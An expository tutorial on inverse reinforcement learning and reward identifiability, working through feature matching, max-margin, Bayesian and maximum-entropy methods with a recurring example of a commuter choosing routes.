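# Inferring a reward function from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, guided cost learning and the reward models of RLHF

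## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a person guiding a robot's arm. The answer is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem under this name in 1998, and roboticists developed it because they wanted machines to learn from demonstrations. The training of chat assistants now includes a similar attempt to infer a reward from what people do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to turn those judgements into a score, and the language model is then trained to raise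 its score.

### States, actions and rewards

A driver crosses town every evening to get home. At each moment she is in some state, which consists of the junction she has reached, the time and the traffic around her. She picks an action, such as turning left or going straight on. The next state depends partly on chance, since a light may change or a lorry may block the lane. The probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action, are called the transitions. If the state includes everything that affects what comes next, so that how she reached the junction no longer matters, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process.

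Suppose the driver's reward function subtracts one point for each minute on the road and two for each pound of toll. One whole drive, with all its states and actions, is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is its return. The toll bridge takes 20 minutes and costs £4, so its return is −28. The ring road takes 26 minutes and has no toll, so its return is −26, which makes it the better choice. Roboticists often prefer to use cost, which is reward with the sign reversed, so the bridge has a cost of 28 and the ring road a cost of 26, and lower is better. The driver's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

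Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less when the task has no fixed end. The learner doesn't need to know the transitions in advance. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each time it tries an action, it observes the reward r and the next state s′, then moves Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the learner tries every action in every state often enough, and the size of its updates shrinks at the right rate, the estimates converge to the true values. The best policy is then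 to take the action with the highest value in each state.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the reward. That is easy in chess, where a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with wiping a table or scrambling an egg, tasks for which the theory of reinforcement learning gives no guidance on what the reward should be.

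### Turning the question round

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed working back from an agent's behaviour to the reward function it is optimising. The inputs are measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances; measurements of what its senses took in; and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

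The example of the driver shows what each input is for. If she takes the ring road, an observer who assumes she is choosing well can conclude that £4 matters more to her than six minutes, so a pound is worth more to her than a minute and a half. This choice sets no upper limit on that figure. If the ring road takes 30 minutes on another evening and she pays for the bridge, a pound must be worth less than two and a half minutes. Observing her in varied circumstances narrows the range of possible rewards, though seldom to just one. The record of what she perceived matters because she may have taken the bridge without knowing it was jammed, and an observer who missed this would misread her priorities. The model of the environment supplies the times and tolls of the roads she did not take.

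Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They separated the case in which the observer knows the agent's entire policy from the more realistic one in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. This formulation relies heavily on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. Real drivers miss exits, and much of the later work replaces perfect choice with a model of imperfect choice.

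Control theorists studied an older version of this problem, called inverse optimal control, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) traces to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1964. Many roboticists use "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" interchangeably. Economists independently developed similar mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice, to recover people's preferences from their decisions over time.

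### Why recover a reward at all

The first reason is that people are bad at writing rewards down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of driving, where everyone can list what a good driver cares about but it is hard to specify how to trade the items off. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) asks exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. The reward for cycling may be even harder to specify. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks his students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle, which most people can do but few could write a reward for.

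In *Guided Cost Learning*, a paper on fitting a neural-network cost to human demonstrations, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) wanted a PR2 robot to place a plate gently into a chosen slot of a dish rack. They first wrote the cost by hand, but the robot learned a fast, overly aggressive motion and cracked one of the plates during training. The cost probably penalised the force of arrival too little. This is only one anecdote, and a more patient engineer might have found the missing term. But the researchers could show the robot what they wanted by moving its arm themselves, without having to quantify gentleness.

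A second reason is that a reward can stay the same when the situation changes. If the council doubles the toll, the record of the driver's turns becomes out of date, but she would probably still pay the same amount to save a minute. One can put the new toll into the model, solve again for the best policy, and predict what she will do. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust describe two large applications. Economists estimated Danish households' preferences for cars under the country's very high new-car tax, then computed what the same households would do under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. A team working with Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, fitting 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

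An estimated reward is less certain to transfer to new conditions than the true one, as the robot experiments show. When Finn and colleagues re-optimised the cost their method had learned for the dish rack task for new target positions, the robot succeeded every time. On a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the same procedure got only 34 per cent of the almonds into the target. A policy trained while the cost was still being adjusted to the new cup position managed about 85 per cent, because the original cost captured the task well near the demonstrations but less well further away.

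The third reason for inferring a reward is to explain behaviour. Ng and Russell also proposed IRL as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, in which case the reward is itself the finding. Economists similarly need to know people's preferences to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. This use is more demanding than imitation, because any reward that produces the right behaviour is enough for imitation, while an explanation requires the reward that the agent actually has.

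### Copying without a reward

Someone who only wants a machine to drive home could skip the reward and use behavioural cloning, which trains a policy on the demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as correct answers. Osa and colleagues describe one success, ALVINN, which Carnegie Mellon researchers built in the late 1980s. Its network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, mapped camera images to steering commands and drove a vehicle across North America.

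The weakness is that the learned policy reaches states that differ from those in the data. Supervised learning assumes that later inputs will resemble the training inputs, but a driving policy's actions affect what it sees next. A small steering error puts the car somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has no examples to copy and is more likely to err again.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each, and the copy departs from the expert's action at a rate ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then the copy's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that a single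 error can make costly.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound comes to 100, which is the worst score possible. A simple case reaches it. Suppose a copy of the driver always takes the wrong turn at the first of a hundred junctions but would match her at the other ninety-nine. Tested on her drives, it errs once in a hundred decisions. When it drives on its own, if no route leads back, it never reaches those ninety-nine junctions and every step is a bad one. Errors also build up in milder cases. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a predictor errs at rate ε when given the correct previous output but then has to run on its own outputs. At the same values of T and ε, his formula gives about 29 mistakes. Even a short task can have a hundred steps, since the PR2 arm ran through that many in five seconds.

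To fix this, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert corrects it. The first policy trains on the expert's own trajectories. That policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new policy trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. The learner therefore trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. The extra cost grows as uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on states the learner visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the earlier example, when u is 1, this term is Tε = 1, compared with 100 before. If each mistake takes five steps' worth of cost to repair, the term is 5. If mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the advantage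 over plain cloning disappears.

DAgger also needs an expert to be available to say what to do in positions that no competent driver would get into. A learner with a reward function can instead practise by itself, in the world or in a simulator, using the reward to score its detours and learn how to get back on course. But the reward must then be right about roads that the demonstrator never took, and her drives are poor evidence about those.

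### Entropy and KL divergence

Methods for inferring a reward have to compare one pattern of behaviour with another, and they lean on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

A driver's choice between two routes has entropy 0 if they always take the ring road, 0.33 if they take it nine times in ten, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if they are equally likely to take either route.

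The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

KL(p‖q) measures how much more probable outcomes are under p than under q, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite if something possible under p is impossible under q. For the nine-in-ten driver measured against the coin-tosser it is 0.37, but in the other direction it is 0.51, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. The choice of direction also affects what is learned. Suppose an expert passes a parked lorry on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the learner can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles. Minimising KL(expert‖learner), as maximum likelihood does, centres the curve between the two, so the car heads for the lorry, whereas minimising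 KL(learner‖expert) makes the learner settle on one side.

Demonstrations are one kind of evidence about a reward, and comparisons are another. A person who cannot fly a helicopter can often still judge which of two flights was better.

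## How much of the reward the data can determine

Even if an observer knew exactly how often the driver takes each turn at every junction, and had the right model of how she chooses, many different rewards would still fit her behaviour. Watching her for longer on the same roads wouldn't narrow them down, because they all predict the same behaviour there. Statisticians call such a reward partially identifiable.

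### Rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave an exact condition for a reward to make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector R with one entry per state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes the expert's action in every state, and Pₐ the table for some other action a. An agent who follows the expert collects the reward of the present state plus the discounted value of the next, so the values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's action is optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to:

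(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every other action a

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, so every route is optimal, including the driver's. A constant reward has the same effect. If the reward may also depend on the action, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that another solution is a reward that is positive for whatever the expert did in each state and zero for anything else. That reward reproduces the driver's route but contains no information about time or tolls.

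To choose among the rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal, Ng and Russell looked for the one with the widest gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one. As The Gradient explains, they capped the size of the rewards so that the gap could not grow without limit, and added a penalty that pushes most entries of R to zero. Linear programming finds the answer efficiently. But if the driver is nearly indifferent between the bridge and the ring road, a rule that favours wide gaps will pick the wrong reward.

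### Potential shaping

A whole family of equivalent rewards comes from moving reward between the steps of a trajectory. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state and is zero wherever an episode ends. Then replace the reward r for each move with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Potential shaping changes the reward for each step by adding the discounted potential of the state reached and subtracting the potential of the state left. Along a route, each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the two terms cancel after discounting. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every route from that start, so the ranking of routes does not change.

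Suppose a driver can get from S to her goal G through A or through B. The route through A gives rewards of 0 and then 3, while the route through B gives 2 and then 0, so A is better by 3 to 2. Let γ = 1, Φ(A) = 5 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The reward for moving from S to A becomes 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, and the reward for moving from A to G becomes 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, so the total is still 3. The route through B still totals 2 because Φ is zero at every state on it.

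Now the council closes the road out of A, so any drive to A ends there. Under the true reward, she gets 0 points for driving to A and 2 for going through B, so she should go through B. Under the shaped reward, she gets 5 points for A and 2 for B, so a planner using it would send her into the dead end. The 5 points for arriving at A were balanced by a penalty for leaving, which she no longer incurs. Episodes now end at A, and a potential has to be zero wherever episodes end, so the shaped reward is no longer equivalent to the true one.

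### What imperfect choices add

A perfect driver always goes through A, which shows that A is better but not by how much. An imperfect driver's choices can also show the size of the difference. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so a driver who values A at 3 and B at 2 goes through A 73 per cent of the time. An observer who knows how noisy her choices are can infer from that percentage that she values A one point more than B.

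They cannot work out how the points are spread over the journey. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values, so she would still go through A 73 per cent of the time under the shaped reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the proof for an agent who maximises reward plus the entropy of her choices, which leads to the same kind of exponential rule. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left if the observer knows the transitions and the discount factor.

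Cao and colleagues, who study the same kind of agent, measure the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. In a town with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, there are 3,000 unknown rewards, and perfect knowledge of the driver's habits supplies only 2,000 numbers. The missing numbers are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of those values, exactly one reward fits both them and the observed policy.

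If we set all the values to zero, the reward that fits is the logarithm of the policy. In the example, the reward is ln 0.73 = −0.31 for turning towards A, ln 0.27 = −1.31 for turning towards B, and 0 for every later move. This reward explains the driver's choices perfectly, but behavioural cloning would have found the same information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show more generally that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies.

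They also prove that for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of demonstrations. This is faster than the rate in earlier results, but their measure counts error in each direction of the weight space only to the extent that the behaviour reveals that direction. Ten times as many drives would cut the squared error in A's one-point lead roughly tenfold, but would not help determine whether reaching A is worth 0 or 5.

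### What each source of data leaves open

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group together the rewards that would produce identical data from a given source, and separately group those that would give identical results in a given use. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if all the rewards in each data group also give the same result.

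Their rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, which creates an ambiguity besides shaping. Suppose a turn leads to a green light half the time and a red one half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome and a reward of 11 for green and −9 for red both average 1, so the driver's choices cannot tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Their main results, for unlimited data, are these:

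| What the learner observes | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known noise | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, and the rewards of moves that no trajectory can reach | Yes |
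| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible moves | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons | At least the scale of the reward, on top of what noisy comparisons leave open | Not in general, if outcomes depend on chance |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much because they include comparisons of a single move with no move. A person's judgement between the drive from S to A and no move would show whether the drive was worth 0 or 5, which no comparison of complete journeys can show.

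Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. A perfect judge always picks the better route, whether it is better by one point or by three. A Boltzmann-rational judge picks it 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so the error rate reveals the size of the difference. Sizes matter when chance is involved. If three routes are worth 0, 2 and 3, the middle one is better than a coin toss between the other two, which averages 1.5. If they are worth 0, 1 and 3, the coin toss is better, though the order of the routes is the same. Inferring sizes from error rates depends heavily on assumptions, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. The noise must have exactly the Boltzmann form, and people must judge each pair often enough to show its error rate. If the assumed model of human error is wrong, the learner will infer the wrong sizes.

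The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparing finished items reveals only differences between rewards, never their absolute level. Practitioners therefore set the level by convention. A more flexible reward model can leave more undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that learns both an average score for each answer and a spread around it. Doubling every score and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Adding two "anchor" judgements of each answer, made without comparing it to others, is enough to determine both quantities.

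The "yes" entries in the table also assume that the learner finds an optimal policy, which real reinforcement learning often fails to do. Two rewards can have the same best action but rank all the other actions differently. For example, an optimal driver never crashes and never takes a pointless detour, so a reward fitted to her choices could rank the crash above the detour. This does no harm if the optimiser finds her route, but it could do a lot of harm if the optimiser finds only a suboptimal one. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, though they leave open what data that would take. Boltzmann-rational behaviour is safer here, since shaping and S′-redistribution both preserve the ranking in a fixed environment.

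Recorded drives give less information than a full policy, because they cover only the places the driver goes. If she drives optimally, the rewards elsewhere could have almost any value, as long as they are not high enough to make leaving her usual route a better choice.

### Narrowing the set with a second environment

The shaped and true rewards in the example can favour different routes when the driver is less patient. With γ = 0.5, the true reward makes route A worth 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B is better at 2. The shaped reward makes A worth 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so A is still better. Observing which route an impatient driver with the same tastes takes would therefore show which reward is right.

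Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two entropy-maximising agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transitions. If the two settings differ enough, the agents' policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The settings differ enough when a certain system of linear equations, with one equation for each state and action and two unknowns per state, has only trivial solutions. If the settings are nearly alike, the system is badly conditioned, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the corresponding conditions for two and three experts.

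Observing the driver under a deadline can sometimes substitute for observing her in a second environment. As the deadline approaches, she has less future to plan for and her behaviour changes, which helps to separate the rewards she collects now from those she expects later. Cao and colleagues show that this can also determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward does not change over time, the observer knows what the end itself is worth, and the driver's actions can lead to sufficiently varied journeys.

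All of this assumes that the observer knows the discount factors. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for any reward and any two discount factors, one can construct a second reward that has the same optimal policies at the second discount factor as the original reward has at the first. An observer who has to guess how patient the driver is can therefore explain the same route with a different reward for each guess.

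An observer who can choose the agent's environments can determine more of the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner who can put the agent in any environment can recover a reward over d states to within an error ε, using a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε). Doubling the number of states therefore adds only a fixed number of environments. Few observers have that freedom outside a simulator, so the paper also gives a method for choosing from a restricted set of environments, which picks those that rule out the most remaining rewards.

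Economists more often fix the missing numbers by assumption. They assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, and Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards. In John Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. This method gives a unique answer, but the answer is correct only if the anchor's assumed reward is correct. Suppose an analyst knows the payoffs on route B and wrongly assumes that leaving A is worth 0. To match the driver's habits, the analyst must infer that reaching A is worth 3. If the road out of A is closed, a driver following this reward goes to A, as she did under the shaped reward. Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn the split between reward and potential from the data, but Kang finds that the best-known attempt, adversarial IRL, succeeds only under four restrictive conditions.

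### The same environment or a changed one

Before choosing a method or collecting data, a practitioner should decide whether the reward has to work only in the environment that produced the data or also in a changed one. If the roads, the discount factor and the places where a drive can end will all stay the same, searching for the one true reward is wasted effort. Any reward from the right group will do, and the practitioner can pick one by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats normalisation as such a convention.

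A reward must be known much more precisely if it is to be used in a changed environment. Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting, that a model fitted only to old decisions mispredicts new ones once policy changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value wherever the transitions have changed. If the traffic light in the earlier example turns red nine times in ten, the reward that gives 1 for either colour still averages 1, while the one that gives 11 and −9 averages −7.

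Writing the reward in terms of states and actions alone removes S′-redistribution, but shaping can still cause problems. Suppose that at S a left turn leads to A and a right turn to B, and the learner attaches its rewards to the turns. A diversion then swaps the two roads, so that a right turn leads to A. Under the true reward, turning right now earns 2 and leaving A earns 3, for a total of 5, while turning left earns nothing. Under the shaped reward, turning right earns 2 − 2 = 0 and turning left earns 5, because the learner estimated the value of a left turn from the old road layout.

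Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward learned across several environments will transfer, even if it is not fully identified, when the environments' transition tables are linearly independent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also stops short of full identification and seeks a reward that leads a player to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible for an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the problem harder by treating the agent's beliefs as unknown too. Those beliefs matter because a driver unaware of the toll would react differently to a new sign from one who doesn't mind paying. The paper therefore examines which actions remain possible given everything the observer cannot rule out.

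If you expect the environment to change, the most useful data come from conditions like those you expect after the change. If the council plans to close the road out of A, a week of drives from the last time it was closed is more useful than another year of drives with it open.

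## Choosing a model of the demonstrator and fitting a reward in a known environment

To infer a reward from a driver's routes, an observer has to assume something about how well she chooses. Suppose three routes lead to her home, 1, 2 and 3 miles long. In ten drives she takes the shortest seven times, the middle one twice and the longest once, so her mean distance is 1.4 miles. If she disliked distance and always chose the best route, she would have taken the shortest every time. The observer can treat the three longer drives as lapses by an otherwise optimal driver, or model her choices as noisy. Researchers tried both approaches between 2004 and 2010, with methods that assumed a complete map of the environment.

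### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng based their 2004 method on features, which are measurements of a state, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s), in which only the weights w are unknown. The expected return of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]  and  J(π) = w·μ(π)

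Each entry of μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of one feature under the policy π. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner can therefore perform as well as the expert without identifying the expert's weights.

The method finds such a policy with a loop:

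1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection does almost as well as the expert, whatever the expert's weights are. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random before each trip.

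In the three-route example, if the loop starts with the longest route, the next policy it finds always takes the shortest. A mixture that takes the shortest route on 80 per cent of trips and the longest on the other 20 per cent has a mean of 1.4 miles, the same as the driver's. The mixture is as good as her driving by any reward that depends only on distance, but it predicts her choices poorly because it never takes the middle route, which she took twice.

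Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulator of motorway driving, with 15 features for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that caused as many as possible. They judged that the learned policies reproduced every style. The nasty driver scored 0.117 on the collision feature, and the policy learned from that driver scored 0.133. The learned weight on collisions was negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one, although the method is not guaranteed to produce sensible weights.

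Two minutes of demonstration is much less data than the theory requires. With 15 features, the bound requires about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a return within a tenth of the maximum possible. The bound covers the worst case, and the simulator was an easier case. The researchers also judged success in the simulator mostly by eye.

### Planning with a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor robots to learn from paths that a teacher had drawn on maps. They looked for weights that make the teacher's path better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how much the two paths differ. One measure of the difference is the number of map cells on the alternative path that the teacher did not visit. With this measure, the required margin is much larger for a path through a different valley than for one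 that strays by a single cell.

Each training step gives a bonus to the cells the teacher avoided and then runs an ordinary route planner. If the planner still returns the teacher's path, the margin is wide enough. If it returns another path, the learner raises the cost of the features that appear more in that path and lowers the cost of those that appear more in the teacher's. The step needs only a fast planner, so the method can handle large maps. It can also learn from several maps at once, each with its own start and goal.

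After Ratliff and colleagues trained their learner on a single path along a road, it followed roads in another part of a satellite image. When they trained it on a single path under tree cover, it stayed in the trees. They also trained a classifier to copy the teacher's next step. The classifier predicted that step correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths matched the teacher's poorly, as one would expect when errors compound.

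The margin causes trouble if the demonstrator is inconsistent. Suppose the driver's chosen route must beat each alternative by one point, and the penalty equals any shortfall. For the drives in the example, the penalty is smallest when each mile deducts 1 point. If she had taken the shortest route five times, the middle one three times and the longest twice, it would be smallest when distance deducts nothing. Increasing the deduction per mile reduces the shortfall on the five shortest drives but increases it on the other five, and twice as fast on the longest two. The fitted reward would therefore ignore distance, even though she takes the shortest route most often.

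Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made this objection more generally in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ratliff and colleagues' method struggles when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens with imperfect people or incomplete maps. Ratliff and colleagues could reply that they aimed to reproduce a teacher's paths and did not claim that the teacher had a true reward. Commuters' routes often fail to beat the alternatives by the required margin, though a path that a teacher draws carefully may well do so.

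### A distribution over rewards

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and an observer can keep all of them and give each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start with a prior P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward is before any observation, and update it by Bayes' rule after each action:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b))

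The product runs over the observed pairs of state and action, and the sum runs over the actions b available in each state. Q*(s, a) is the action value that Q-learning estimates for the reward R. This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to one action at a time, and α expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions.

The driver's earlier choices showed that a pound is worth between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes to her. If α is very large and the prior is uniform, every value in that range is equally probable, and the mean is 2. A new bridge then opens that saves 7 minutes for a £3 toll. At the mean value the toll is worth 6 minutes, so a planner acting for her should take the bridge, although there is about a one in six chance that she would rather have kept the money. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning for the mean reward minimises expected loss in general, because the value of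 any fixed policy is linear in the reward.

The prior lets an observer add outside knowledge. For example, most states in many tasks have a reward near zero, and a Laplace prior expresses this with its sharp peak at zero. Ramachandran and Amir show that if the expert's whole policy is known and optimal, the most probable reward under a Laplace prior is the one Ng and Russell's method would return. They prefer the mean reward to the most probable one because the distribution over rewards often has several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest.

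There is no simple formula for the mean, so they estimate it with a random walk through the space of rewards. Each step proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it according to how probable the new reward is relative to the old. Checking a reward requires its optimal policy, which takes a lot of computation to find from scratch, so the algorithm keeps the previous policy and updates it only when another action becomes better. In random simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, the estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies performed closer to optimal.

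Between rewards that predict the same behaviour, the prior alone decides, however many drives the observer records.

### Probabilities for whole routes

Ziebart and colleagues applied the noise to complete trajectories instead of single actions. Many distributions over trajectories can match the same features. For example, taking the three routes in proportions of 80, 0 and 20 per cent gives a mean of 1.4 miles, as do proportions of 60, 40 and 0 per cent and many others. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrated features, they chose the one with the highest entropy. These two mixtures have entropies of 0.50 and 0.67, and the highest for any mixture with the same mean is 0.81. Any other choice would assume preferences among the routes that the features do not show.

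Maximising entropy under these constraints always leads to the same form:

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,  where Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) over all trajectories

Here c(τ) = θ·f(τ) is the cost of a trajectory, f(τ) is the total of each feature along it, and θ holds one weight per feature. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra point of cost divides a route's probability by e, or about 2.7. (The same formula applied to pairs of options underlies learning from comparisons.)

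The weights that match the features are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. Write f̃ for the average features of the demonstrations. The average negative log-probability of a demonstration is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ + ln Z(θ)

The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of ln Z is (1/Z) Σ −f(τ) exp(−θ·f(τ)), which is minus the average of f(τ) under the model. So

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E_p[f(τ)]

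The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the expected features. If the demonstrations contain less of a feature than the model predicts, gradient descent raises that feature's cost. At the minimum the two are equal, so the fitted model has the same expected return as the demonstrator for any reward that is linear in these features, as in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

For the three routes, the only feature is length, and θ is the cost per mile:

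| θ | Probability of 1 mile | 2 miles | 3 miles | Mean length | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.62 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.425 | −0.025 |
| 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 0 |

At θ = 0 the modelled driver is indifferent and the mean is 2.0 miles, above the real driver's 1.4. A descent step of size 1 raises θ to 0.6, and further steps bring it to about 1.06, where the two means agree. The fitted probabilities differ slightly from her actual frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 because the fit only has to reproduce the mean.

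Any minimum that descent finds is global, because the second derivative of L is the variance of the features under the model, which is never negative. The variance also determines how precisely θ can be estimated. In the example it is 0.40, so ten drives give a standard error of about 0.5, and the true cost per mile could plausibly be from near 0 to about 2.

θ measures how much the driver dislikes distance relative to how noisy her choices are, so a driver with the same tastes who chose twice as consistently would have a θ twice as large. The model also assumes the noise is random, so if a driver always overlooks a certain shortcut, the fit will treat her oversight as a preference.

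### Computing Z one junction at a time

The number of routes across a city grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can add them up one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by reusing the sums for shared stretches of road. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from s to the goal. Then Z(goal) = 1, and elsewhere

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(−c(s, a)) Z(s′)

where s′ is the place that action a leads to. Suppose the driver can go from S straight home in 1 mile, or go 1 mile to a junction M and then take a road of either 1 or 2 miles. These are the same three routes. At θ = 1, Z(M) = e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 0.503. Then Z(S) = e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ × 0.503 = 0.553, which is also what we get by adding the three routes separately.

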